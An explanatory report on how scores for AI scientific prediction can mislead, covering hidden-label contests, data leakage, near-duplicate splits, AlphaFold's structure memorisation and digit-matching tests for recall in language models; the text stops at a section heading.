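# Judging and Forecasting Step Changes in Scientific Prediction by AI

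## What does a score on hidden answers measure?

In a hidden-label task, the predictor sees the inputs while someone else holds the correct answers and scores the predictions. For example, the inputs may be the structures of molecules and the answers a property measured in a laboratory. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite scores on these tasks as evidence of scientific progress. Whether a higher score reflects a real gain depends on how the organisers ran the test and what information reached the developers' models beforehand. Even a real gain may not be a step change, which is a gain that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend and that holds on new data.

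Scoring predictions against hidden answers is older than current AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, had seen AI researchers fall far short of their promises. The agency moved the field to concrete problems with public data for building models, and measured performance on data that had not been used to build them. Biologists have run a contest of this kind, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), since 1994. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed all earlier methods at CASP.

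### The parts of a contest

One example is solubility, the maximum concentration that a substance reaches in a given solvent at a fixed temperature and pressure. It affects how much of a drug the body can absorb. Measuring a single data point can take days, according to *SC3*, a benchmark for solubility prediction (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose that an organiser has measured the solubility in water of 6,000 molecules. The organiser publishes 5,000 of them together with their values, and these are the training data. For the other 1,000, the test set, the organiser publishes the structures and keeps back the values. Each value kept back is a label, the correct answer for one test item. A team fits a model to the training data, runs it on the test set and sends in 1,000 predictions. One complete set of predictions is a submission. Chemists express solubility on a logarithmic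 scale, and the organiser counts a prediction as correct if it lies within 0.5 units of the label, which means within a factor of about three. The score is the percentage of correct predictions. (Most real contests use an average error instead, but percentages make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

Teams want to know how they are doing before the contest ends, so the organiser can use part of the test set, say 400 molecules, for a public leaderboard that ranks teams while the contest runs. The remaining 600 labels give no feedback until the end, when they decide the final ranking, called the private leaderboard. Some contests don't keep the two sets of labels separate. In *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*, an organiser on the contest platform DrivenData explained that the public leaderboard generally uses between a third and a half of the test set, while the final score uses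 all of it, including the labels that have already given feedback.

A real contest like this ran in 2025 and 2026. Hugging Face's *Advancing Predictive ADMET Modeling Through Community-Driven Science* (2025) announced it. A drug company had released more than 7,000 molecules, and contestants had to predict nine properties, including solubility, for test molecules of which they saw only the structures. About 370 groups sent in more than 4,000 submissions, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026).

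A score reflects the model, the data and human judgement together, so a better score need not mean a better algorithm. The winning team, from the company Inductive Bio, reported noticing an odd cluster of solubility values among the early molecules. It suspected that the laboratory had first tested at a lower maximum concentration, and that this had capped the values recorded for very soluble molecules. The team replaced the suspect values with a higher estimate, and its error on the final test set fell. It also trained on data from outside the contest.

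### What the score estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the average error of a model *f* on a test set of *n* items as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is the structure of a molecule, *y* its label, *f(x)* the model's prediction and ℓ the penalty for a miss. In the solubility contest the penalty is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so a score of 70% is an average error of 0.30. Nobody needs predictions for these particular 1,000 molecules, since the organiser already has the values. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

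$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new molecules from the same source. The test score is a good estimate of it under three conditions: the model is independent of the test items, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

The number of items a test needs can be calculated. With 10,000 items, chance moves an accuracy score by at most about one percentage point either way at the usual 95% confidence level, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). With the example's 1,000 molecules and a score near 65%, the same calculation gives about three points either way, so two methods whose scores differ by three points may well be equally good.

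Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that if training and test molecules come at random from one pool, every correlation in the training data also appears in the test data. That includes correlations that have nothing to do with chemistry. If the laboratory measured all its fluorine compounds on a faulty instrument, a model could learn the fault and score better for it. Hardt and Recht (2021) write in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that generalisation in this sense is about doing well on more data from the same source, and "decidedly *not*" about other sources. The ExpansionRx organisers came somewhat closer to real use by supplying molecules from earlier in the company's projects and testing on later ones.

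### Why hiding the labels is not enough

Hiding the test labels stops contestants from copying them, but information about the labels that would not be available in real use can still reach a method. This is called leakage. Someone may have published the solubility of a test molecule years ago, in a paper that a language model trained on. The training data may contain a molecule so similar to a test molecule that copying its label gives a good answer. The inputs themselves can also reveal the labels. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the files' timestamps were enough to make predictions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a medical case in which models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images, most likely because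 of some pattern in the wording of the questions.

The organiser also deliberately releases information about the labels each time it returns a score to a team. Hardt and Recht's reasoning implies that a team's twentieth submission can contain at least nineteen bits of this information. Even if a team learns nothing from its scores, it gains by reporting the best of several submissions, because the best score is partly luck. This gain is called the selection effect. If the team also uses the scores to choose its next submission, it can fit the quirks of that particular test set, which is called adaptive overfitting.

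An observed score is therefore a sum:

**observed score = real skill + leakage + selection effect + chance**

Real skill is the score the method would average on an unlimited number of new cases from the same source, with no information about their labels. Leakage is the extra score from label information that reached the method through the data. The selection effect is the average extra score from choosing among attempts, including any gain from tuning to returned scores. Chance is the effect of which items happened to land in the test set. It can be negative, and it averages zero for a submission fixed in advance.

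Recht and colleagues similarly split the difference between a model's error on an old test set and its error on a newly collected one into three parts: the effect of adapting to the old test set, the effect of any difference between the two sources, and random sampling. They compared many models because, for a single model, there is no clear way to tell adaptation from a change of source. Likewise, the four-part sum lists what to look for, but the score alone is not enough to work out the size of each part.

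Suppose an older method scores 60% on a test set of 1,000 molecules and a new one scores 70%. The organiser had too few molecules for a private leaderboard, so every submission received a score on the full test set.

| Part of the score | Older method | New method | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real skill | 61 | 65 | 4 |
| Leakage | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Selection effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance | −1 | 1 | 2 |
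| Observed score | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The leakage comes from 100 test molecules whose solubility appears in papers the new model trained on. With skill alone, the model would get 65 of them right, but it gets 95, and the extra 30 correct answers add three points on a test of 1,000. The selection effect arises because the new method's developers submitted five equally skilled variants, whose scores typically varied by a little under a point, and reported the best. On average, the best of five such scores is about one point above their mean. Chance also raised the new method's score by a point and lowered the older one's by a point, which is well within the three-point margin for a test of this size.

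An outsider sees only the scores of 60 and 70, but the organiser can leave out the 100 exposed molecules. On the other 900, the older method gets 540 right and the new one 605, so the gain shrinks from 10 points to 7.2. The organiser can then measure fresh molecules from the same source and accept a single submission per team, fixed in advance. This removes the selection effect, so the expected gain is the true 4 points. The fresh molecules also bring new random variation, so a test on another 1,000 could easily show a gain of 2 or 6 points. In this example the new method really is better, but by less than half of the headline gain of 10 points.

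### Three claims that run together

Announcements of a high score tend to mix three claims of very different strength: that the method scores higher on this test, that it predicts better on the cases working scientists bring to it, and, strongest of all, that it speeds up scientific discovery. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general rule that a measured performance supports a further conclusion only together with extra assumptions, and that more ambitious conclusions need evidence for more assumptions.

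The claim of **a higher score on this test** needs the least evidence. Both methods must be scored on the same items under the same rule. Attributing the difference to skill also requires a search for leakage, a count of the submissions behind the reported score, and a margin larger than chance would produce.

**Better prediction in the field** needs tests on the kinds of cases users will have, with a penalty that reflects how much each mistake matters to them. A test can fail on either count even if its answers were truly hidden. Ramani and colleagues assembled data on 206 solvents, but the five most common account for 37.5% of the measurements. An ordinary average error therefore depends heavily on a few solvents, and a model can fail on the rare ones with little effect on its score. Collaborative Drug Discovery reports a related problem in the ExpansionRx contest, where the best-performing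 solubility model concentrated on highly soluble molecules, which made up most of the data. This lowered its leaderboard error but made it worse on poorly soluble molecules, the ones a drug chemist most wants to identify.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case in weather forecasting. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat the leading physics-based system on several standard measures. But its longer-range forecasts were often too smooth, and it gave no estimates of uncertainty, which planners of energy supply rely on. Its scores, though sound, did not settle whether an energy company should use it. Blind tests, in which the labels were unknown or unpublished when the predictions were made, give stronger evidence about the field than old data. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), they often expose areas where existing benchmarks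 fail to predict.

**Faster scientific discovery** is a claim about research as a whole, and prediction is one step in it. A better solubility model shortens a drug project only if solubility was holding the project up. The organisers of the DREAM prediction contests in biology had hoped the contests would yield new biological knowledge. After the third round, they reported in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* that this had not yet happened. The submitted models were either good at predicting or open to interpretation, but not both, and the organisers thought new knowledge required both.

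*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points out that an AI system's score gives the same credit to an answer worked out from the data as to one remembered from training, but a discovery has no answer to remember. The study gave AI agents the same problems with the data intact, withdrawn or reversed. The agents kept most of their accuracy without the data. When answers also had to change with the data to count as correct, accuracy was only 41%.

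Evidence for the discovery claim has to come from research itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging systems by what they go on to discover, how reliably they do it, and how much human scientific work remains hidden in the result. The most direct test of speed would be a randomised trial in which some research teams work with the tool and others without it, and the outcome is the time or money each team needs to reach a confirmed finding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier. For instance, a trial that counted candidate molecules proposed per week could show a large gain while the number of working drugs stayed the same.

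## How do test answers leak into a model's training?

In the solubility example, the new method gained three points because papers in its training data reported the solubility of 100 test molecules. Most leakage is harder to spot. Contest organisers keep the test labels from contestants, but in ordinary research one team usually has the whole dataset, splits it into training and test items itself, and builds the model with access to both. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, identified this access as a frequent cause of leakage and sorted the resulting errors into eight types.

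### The routes

The simplest route is a duplicate. If a dataset merges several sources, the same molecule may appear in it twice, and a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Researchers also create duplicates when they balance a dataset. If one class is rare, say 50 toxic molecules among 1,000, they often copy its rows, and if they do this before splitting, copies of one molecule end up in both sets. Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, includes cases of duplicates across the split in toxicology, radiology, autism diagnosis and dermatology.

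Preparing the data can also leak labels. Researchers commonly rescale each column of a table, fill in missing values or discard uninformative columns, and it is convenient to do this once for all rows, including the test rows. Filling a gap with the column's average reveals almost nothing about the test labels, but choosing columns by how well they match the labels can reveal a lot. Suppose a team measures 5,000 genes in 100 patients and keeps the 20 genes that best separate the sick from the healthy. Some genes will separate the two groups by chance. If the team used all 100 patients to choose, these chance matches hold in the test patients too, and the model scores well using genes unrelated to the disease. Target encoding, which replaces a category, such as the name of a chemical supplier, with the average label of its rows, carries a similar risk. If the average includes test rows, each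 test item's own label becomes part of its input.

Sometimes an input is a proxy for the label. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies of kidney disease. Many studies in this field use blood creatinine or a filtration rate as an input, although doctors define the disease by those same measurements. The studies with high leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, against 80.2% for those with none. The two groups of studies used different patients, so leakage need not explain the whole gap. The reviewers also added the defining measurements to four models that lacked them, and accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points. The models had started at 92.5%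 or higher, so they had little room to improve, and three reached 100%.

The same patient or laboratory can supply both training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images, in which different images from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers' claim was about new patients, but they tested the model on patients who were already in the training set. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) explains a similar problem with laboratories. If one laboratory processed most of the samples from sick patients and another processed most of those from healthy people, a model can score well by picking up slight differences in equipment or handling.

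A random split can also train a model on the future and test it on the past. If a bank randomly splits ten years of card transactions, the model trains on frauds from the same months as the test frauds, and on later frauds that use tricks nobody knew about when some of the test frauds happened. In real use, the bank has only past transactions to train on. Princeton's list includes a review that found this kind of error in 11 of 58 software-engineering papers.

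Finally, the training set may contain near-duplicates, items that closely resemble a test item and probably have a similar label. They are the hardest to remove, because no clear line separates similar items from different ones. They matter most in chemistry and biology, where researchers tend to study families of related molecules and proteins.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey covers 22 papers, from 17 scientific fields, that reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 found leakage, with 294 affected studies in total. The living version of the survey, which Princeton last updated in May 2024, lists 41 such papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

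These counts do not show what share of all research is affected, because the survey includes only papers that found errors. The rates in individual reviews range from 18 of 122 studies in one brain imaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the published papers and not the code. They also define leakage broadly enough to include test sets that do not represent the cases the claim is about, such as an autism diagnosis set that left out borderline children.

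Leakage can change a field's conclusions as well as its scores. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of them. In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together. In another, the inputs included some that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

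### How much each route adds

Two studies from 2026 compared these routes. Both report results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). In a test with two classes, such as toxic and harmless molecules, AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic molecule higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

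Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 public tabular datasets with two classes to predict and a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth ran each analysis twice on identical splits, once correctly and once with a single deliberate error. The difference in AUC between the two runs is the effect of the error. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used the same paired design on a smaller scale, making 600 comparisons across eight datasets, five kinds of leakage, three kinds of model and five random splits.

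| Error | Average gain in AUC, Roth | Average gain in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling columns using all rows | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all rows | not tested | −0.001 |
| Choosing columns using all labels | 0.001 on ordinary tables; 0.018 on tables with many columns per row | 0.019 |
| Target encoding using all labels | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Copies of test rows in the training set | 0.013 to 0.026 (10% copied) | 0.015 (20% copied) |
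| Random split of data that change over time | 0.023 | not tested |

The studies agree closely where they overlap. Preparing the training and test data together without using labels adds almost nothing to the score, even though textbooks warn against it, while errors that expose test labels add about two hundredths. The studies appear to disagree only about the effect of choosing columns, and that difference comes from the data. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random numbers to every table, so many columns could match the labels by chance. Its result is close to Roth's for tables with many columns.

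Missing values may be an exception to the reassuring result on data preparation. Sharma filled gaps with a column's median, which carries very little information between the training and test data. Methods that fill gaps using the labels or similar rows carry much more. This may explain why filling gaps in the training and test data together distorted results in the civil-war research but not in Sharma's tests.

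The averages also hide large differences. Target encoding added 0.098 on one of Sharma's datasets and almost nothing on another, where the score without leakage was already close to 1. The 95% interval for its average across the eight datasets runs from 0.006 to 0.049. In both studies, flexible models gained the most from duplicates. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can isolate single rows, gained 0.026 in Sharma's study, while logistic regression gained 0.007. Leakage also tends to inflate scores more on small datasets. When Roth copied the rows of the rarer class before splitting, AUC rose by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000.

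Roth also counts choosing the best of several tries on the test data as leakage. This selection effect gave some of the largest average gains, about 0.04 for the best of ten, and it behaves differently from the routes above.

A gain of 0.02 is modest, but it is enough to reorder methods that are nearly tied. Inputs that stand in for the label can add far more, and neither 2026 study tested them. In Korkmaz's simulation of 40 patients whose measurements were mostly noise, the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing, until one extra column calculated from the labels raised it to 0.92. Both 2026 studies used tables and conventional models, not proteins, images or text, and their duplicates were exact copies. In chemistry and biology, near-duplicates are the larger problem.

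### Near-duplicates in chemistry and biology

Medicinal chemists usually take a promising structure, make dozens of variants with small changes, and publish the measurements together. A random split scatters these variants across the training and test sets, so most test molecules closely resemble a training molecule, usually one with a similar measured value.

The Korean company VIDRAFT (2026) measured the effect while building FINAL-Bench, a benchmark for predicting the properties of drug molecules. It collected 9,788 molecules with published measurements on hERG, a potassium channel in the heart. Drug developers check for effects on hERG early, because blocking it can cause dangerous irregular heartbeats. VIDRAFT trained a standard model on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. Across five random splits, the average AUC was 0.818. When VIDRAFT trained the same model, with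 the same settings, on molecules reported before 2022 and tested it on later ones, the AUC fell to 0.606.

The gap of 0.21 is about nine times the average effect of time in Roth's tables. Some of it may not be due to leakage. Chemists may have moved on to kinds of molecules that are harder to predict, or laboratories may have changed how they measure the effect. A split by date can also leave less data for training, so Roth added a random split with training sets of the same size and counted only the remaining difference as the effect of time. Still, someone choosing a model to screen next year's molecules should expect performance closer to 0.61 than to 0.82.

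Proteins come in families because many descend from a common ancestor. Related proteins usually keep the same overall shape, even after evolution has replaced more than half of their amino acids, the units that make up a protein's chain. Predicting a protein's shape is therefore much easier if the training set contains a relative. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, also holds many entries for the same popular proteins, often with a different ligand in each. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, as most drugs do. A model tested on a protein with a new ligand may already have trained on that protein with ten other ligands, and can score well by putting the new one where the others went.

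### Splitting by similarity and by time

To remove near-duplicates between the training and test sets, researchers first choose a measure of similarity. For proteins, it is often the percentage of amino acids that match when two sequences are lined up. For small molecules, it is often the overlap between lists of the chemical fragments they contain. Researchers then set a threshold, such as 30% matching amino acids, group items whose similarity exceeds it, and assign each group entirely to one set or the other.

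Grouping works poorly when similarity forms chains. Molecule A may resemble B, and B resemble C, though A and C have little in common. Enough of these links can join most of a dataset into a single group, which can't be divided between training and test sets without separating similar molecules. Steshin's *Lo-Hi*, a benchmark for drug discovery, treats the molecules as a network with a line between each similar pair. An algorithm then searches for the smallest set of molecules whose removal breaks the network into separate parts of balanced size. The benchmark loses a few molecules, but no molecule in one part has a similar one in another.

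Test answers can leak in protein–ligand data when a test pair resembles a training pair in its protein, its ligand or both. *BELKA* (2024), a presentation by the organisers of a 2024 contest on predicting which molecules bind to proteins, reviews the available datasets. It reports known leaks in PoseBusters, a widely used test of about 500 pairs, and describes the splits between training and test data as much better in PLINDER, a newer set of about 450,000 pairs.

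A simpler method is a time split, in which researchers train a model on data from before a chosen date and test it on later data. Outsiders can also use this method to test a finished model they cannot retrain, as long as they know its training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. But a time split does not remove near-duplicates. Biologists keep measuring the proteins that already interest them, so many new entries in the PDB closely resemble old ones.

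Researchers can test how far a model depends on such relatives by comparing its accuracy on test items that have many similar training items with its accuracy on items that have few. AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins together with their ligands. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand induced domain motion* (2026) reports that it places a ligand more accurately when the PDB contains more structures of the same protein with other ligands. Many of these proteins change shape when the right ligand binds. AlphaFold 3 predicted similar changes for molecules that do not bind at all, though with less confidence about where those molecules sat. This suggests that the model was reproducing the shapes most common in its training data rather than working out the change from the interaction between protein and ligand.

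### AlphaFold's reliance on training structures

AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, won the 2020 CASP contest by a wide margin on unpublished structures, so it can clearly predict new cases. But some of its successes may be recall, meaning that the model gives an answer stored during training. Proteins that switch between two quite different shapes can be used to test this, because a model that had learned the physics of folding should find both.

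Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on 92 proteins that switch between two shapes. For most of these proteins, both shapes were probably in the training data. In more than 280,000 predictions, the models produced both shapes for 32 proteins, or 35%. The researchers then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins that had at least one shape missing from the training data. These succeeded for only one of the seven, the closest relative of a protein that was probably in the training set.

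The comparison between 32 of 92 and one of seven is weak evidence on its own, because a method with a 35% success rate would get one or none out of seven nearly a quarter of the time. The failures are more informative. BCCIPα, a human protein whose structure became public after the models' training, shares 80% of its amino acids with a relative, BCCIPβ, but has a completely different measured shape. More than half of the predictions for BCCIPα had the relative's shape, and none had its own. A near-duplicate in the training set usually raises a score, but here it probably led the model to a wrong answer. However, biologists measured BCCIPα while it was bound to another protein, and its shape when alone is unknown.

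The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on RfaH, a bacterial protein. AlphaFold 2 normally compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives, because pairs of positions that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. Chakravarty and colleagues gave the model the sequence of one section of RfaH without any relatives, and allowed it only one pass through the network. All 25 predictions were a bundle of helices, which is the shape of this section in a structure of the whole protein that was probably in the training data. But in laboratory experiments the section on its own folds into a sheet, and the comparison with relatives, when tested separately, also pointed to a sheet. The helices therefore most likely came from the stored structure.

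AlphaFold 2's confidence scores did not reveal the problem. AF-cluster is a method that runs AlphaFold 2 on different subsets of a protein's relatives. About 30% of the shapes it predicted matched neither measured shape, and among its top-ranked predictions the proportion was almost 70%.

Proteins that switch shape are a small and difficult class, so the results do not mean that AlphaFold recalls every structure. A later review, *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025), agrees that memorisation explains the limited success of AF-cluster. It also describes a newer technique, CF-random, which runs AlphaFold on random samples of related protein sequences and finds alternative shapes more often, probably by using evolutionary patterns.

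Another way to look for recall is to change a protein so much that its old shape should no longer be right. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) altered 200 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on the results. AlphaFold 3 predicted the same shapes when up to 40% of the amino acids had been changed, even when the changes were chosen to destabilise the protein. It also predicted the same shapes when 10% of the amino acids had been deleted. ESMFold, which uses a language model of protein sequences, was more sensitive to the changes.

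This stability is partly reasonable, since natural relatives that differ in 40% of their amino acids usually have the same shape. But evolution keeps changes that a protein can tolerate, while changes chosen to be harmful should often make it unfold. Recall could explain why AlphaFold 3 still predicted the old shape. Another possible explanation is that its training data had few examples of unfolded proteins, because it consisted mostly of proteins that had folded well enough to measure.

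Comparing predictions with measured structures of mutated proteins avoids some of this ambiguity. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) did this for proteins with a single changed amino acid. When the mutation greatly altered the structure, AlphaFold 3 missed the alteration, and its predictions were less accurate than a crude estimate that ignored the mutation and used only the ordinary variation between repeated measurements of the original protein. A chemist who wants the general shape of a protein with known relatives may not mind, but a biologist asking what a mutation does can learn little from a high average accuracy about the cases of most interest.

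### What a strict split cannot show

A strict split measures performance on unfamiliar families, which is not always what users need. Kapoor and Narayanan treat similarity between training and test items as leakage unless the claim is about cases that resemble the training data in the same way. A drug chemist improving a known molecule wants predictions for its close variants, so a model that copies from variants already measured is useful. Steshin therefore set two tasks, one for improving known molecules and one for finding new kinds. A method could deserve a high score on the first and a low one on the second. A random split is usually too easy even for this chemist, because it lets the model train on variants that nobody had made when the test molecule was new.

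A model's score can drop under a strict split even if the old score did not come from copying, because the unfamiliar items may be harder or the training set smaller. A score that holds up does not prove that nothing leaked, because every split depends on its measure of similarity. Two proteins with few matching amino acids can still have the same shape or bind the same drug in the same way, but a split by sequence would count them as unrelated and could put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

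Splitting by similarity also requires knowing what the model trained on. Researchers can check every pair in a dataset of a few thousand molecules, but they usually have no list of the training data for a general language model trained on much of the scientific literature. That data may also include a published value in a form that no search for similar molecules would find.

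## How can recall be told apart from prediction in a language model?

Developers of large language models disclose little about their training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the model's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

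Even a full list might not show whether a model recalled or predicted an answer, because papers can report the same molecule's solubility in a table, a supplementary file or a sentence, with different units and different names for the molecule. Outsiders therefore have to infer this from the model's answers.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Economists met this problem when they asked language models to "forecast" past years. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, state it formally. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on data up to 2023 to forecast unemployment in 2015, and wants to know how good a forecaster the model is. The answer of interest is the one it would have given if its training had stopped in 2014. The researcher sees only the answer of the fully trained model:

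$$Y^{*}_t = \arg\max_{y} S_{\theta_t}(y;\,Q_t) \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{LLM}} = \arg\max_{y} S_{\theta}(y;\,Q_t)$$

Here *Q* is the question as it stood at time *t*, and *S* is the model's score for each possible answer *y*. The parameters θ come from training on all the data, while θₜ are the parameters that training only on data from before *t* would have produced. Nobody trained that earlier model, so its answer is missing. The full model may be right because it forecast well or because it recalled the outcome, and it may be wrong because it forecast badly or because it imitated what people believed at the time. Telling the model to ignore later data doesn't help, because the instruction leaves the parameters unchanged. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, the observed answers are compatible with every possible value of the missing one.

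Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Its answers for monthly US unemployment were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before the cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it. The researchers then told the model to disregard everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for later quarters up to its real cutoff, and only 40% for quarters after that. The last figure can cover only five or six quarters, because the data ran for 17 months after the cutoff.

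The argument also applies to chemistry. If a test molecule's solubility was published before the cutoff, a correct answer could come from either recall or prediction. But the argument does not cover tasks whose answer stays the same whatever happened later, such as copying a figure out of a document. It also does not cover labels that were still unpublished when training ended, provided the test has enough of them. Suppose a model gets 75% of 1,000 old molecules right, but only 13 of 20 new ones, or 65%. With 20 molecules, chance can move a score by about 21 points either way, so the ten-point drop may be due to chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a sample of new data should be the main result if it is large enough to be informative. A sample too small for that can't serve as a check on the old data either.

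The proof is also strong because it assumes so little. It allows for a model that stores the right answer but outputs a wrong one, so no pattern of answers could count as evidence. If researchers make some assumptions about how recall behaves, patterns across many items become informative. For example, a model should usually reproduce the exact digits of a stored number, and should retrieve it more easily if many web pages repeat it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) applies this approach to finance with a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that economists can manage leakage by choosing their models and research designs carefully.

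Such tests can provide evidence for or against recall, but they don't show what the model would have scored if it had not seen the labels. As Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, retrieving a stored value proves that the model contains it, but failing to retrieve it may only mean that the researcher used the wrong prompt.

### Matching digits

*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model has memorized published values. The researchers give the model a molecule's structure in SMILES, a text notation in which benzene is c1ccccc1. They ask for a property of the molecule without showing any examples, then compare the answer with the published value digit by digit.

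Suppose the published value is −3.47. A model with a rough grasp of chemistry may answer −3.2 or −3.8. It will often get the first digit right, but when it does, its second digit will match only about one time in ten. A model that has stored the number should get the later digits right almost every time it gets the first right. The test therefore calculates two retention rates: the share of answers with a correct first digit that also have a correct second digit, and the share of those that also have a correct third. Rates near 10% suggest estimation, and rates near 100% suggest recall. The test excludes labels with fewer than three significant digits because they are easy to match by luck.

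They tested nine models from OpenAI and Google on three benchmarks from before 2018. These cover solubility, lipophilicity (how strongly a molecule prefers a fatty solvent to water) and the computed energies of small molecules. For comparison, they also used atomic weights and boiling points, which were certainly in the models' training data, and antiviral measurements released after the models' training cutoffs. In the table, a correlation of 1 means predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the labels, and 0 means they are unrelated.

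| Data | Median correlation | First three digits match | Second digit retained | Third digit retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 0.88 | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Solubility | 0.78 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Computed energies | 0.01 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| New antiviral data | 0.37 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

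The models predicted solubility well, but the later digits were no better than chance, so the models were probably estimating from the structure. The 17.8% for computed energies is not a sign of recall, because many of those labels share the same second digit, which makes chance matches more common.

*Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by the same group, tested 22 models on 12 benchmarks for digit-level retrieval. On five of the benchmarks, more than half of the models retrieved published values. On the other seven, retrieval appeared only in isolated cases. The group's earlier study had cautioned that its negative result applied only to the models and datasets it tested. It also suggested that how a value is published may matter more than its age, since atomic weights appear as plain text on many independent web pages, while benchmark values mostly circulate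 as separate data files.

A positive result shows that the labels were in the training data and that the model can reproduce them, but not how much they added to the score. It can also be a false alarm if the digits can be calculated. A molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights, so a model that adds correctly will match every digit without recalling the label. Joe, Song and Chang (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, found that language models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly through shortcuts, and got worse when a nonlinear formula changed the target values. A very accurate predictor would also match the second digit more than one time in ten. For laboratory measurements, the third digit is safer evidence, since it usually reflects the error of that particular measurement, which no knowledge of chemistry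 could predict.

A negative result rules out only the exact retrieval of many values under the prompt used. The model may still have stored rounded values, or the values of similar molecules. Busch and colleagues detected recall much less often when the prompt told the model to average the values of similar molecules, because averaging removes the exact digits.

A model can even store a value that it seldom outputs. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) showed this by training a small open model on an invented series of 480 monthly values. After training on text that contained each value five times, the model gave answers that were almost unrelated to the true values. Yet its internal probabilities ranked the true value above the alternatives 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In the strongest run, the true value ranked first for 29 of 30 months, but the model answered with it for only five.

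Outsiders usually can't repeat this on a commercial model, because developers do not release the probabilities it requires. The ranking is also harder to interpret for real data. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* notes that models give a high probability to many strings they have not memorised. Kotawala's values were random, so only training on them could raise their rank, but a good chemistry model should rank a true solubility highly even if it never trained on it.

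### Removing the context

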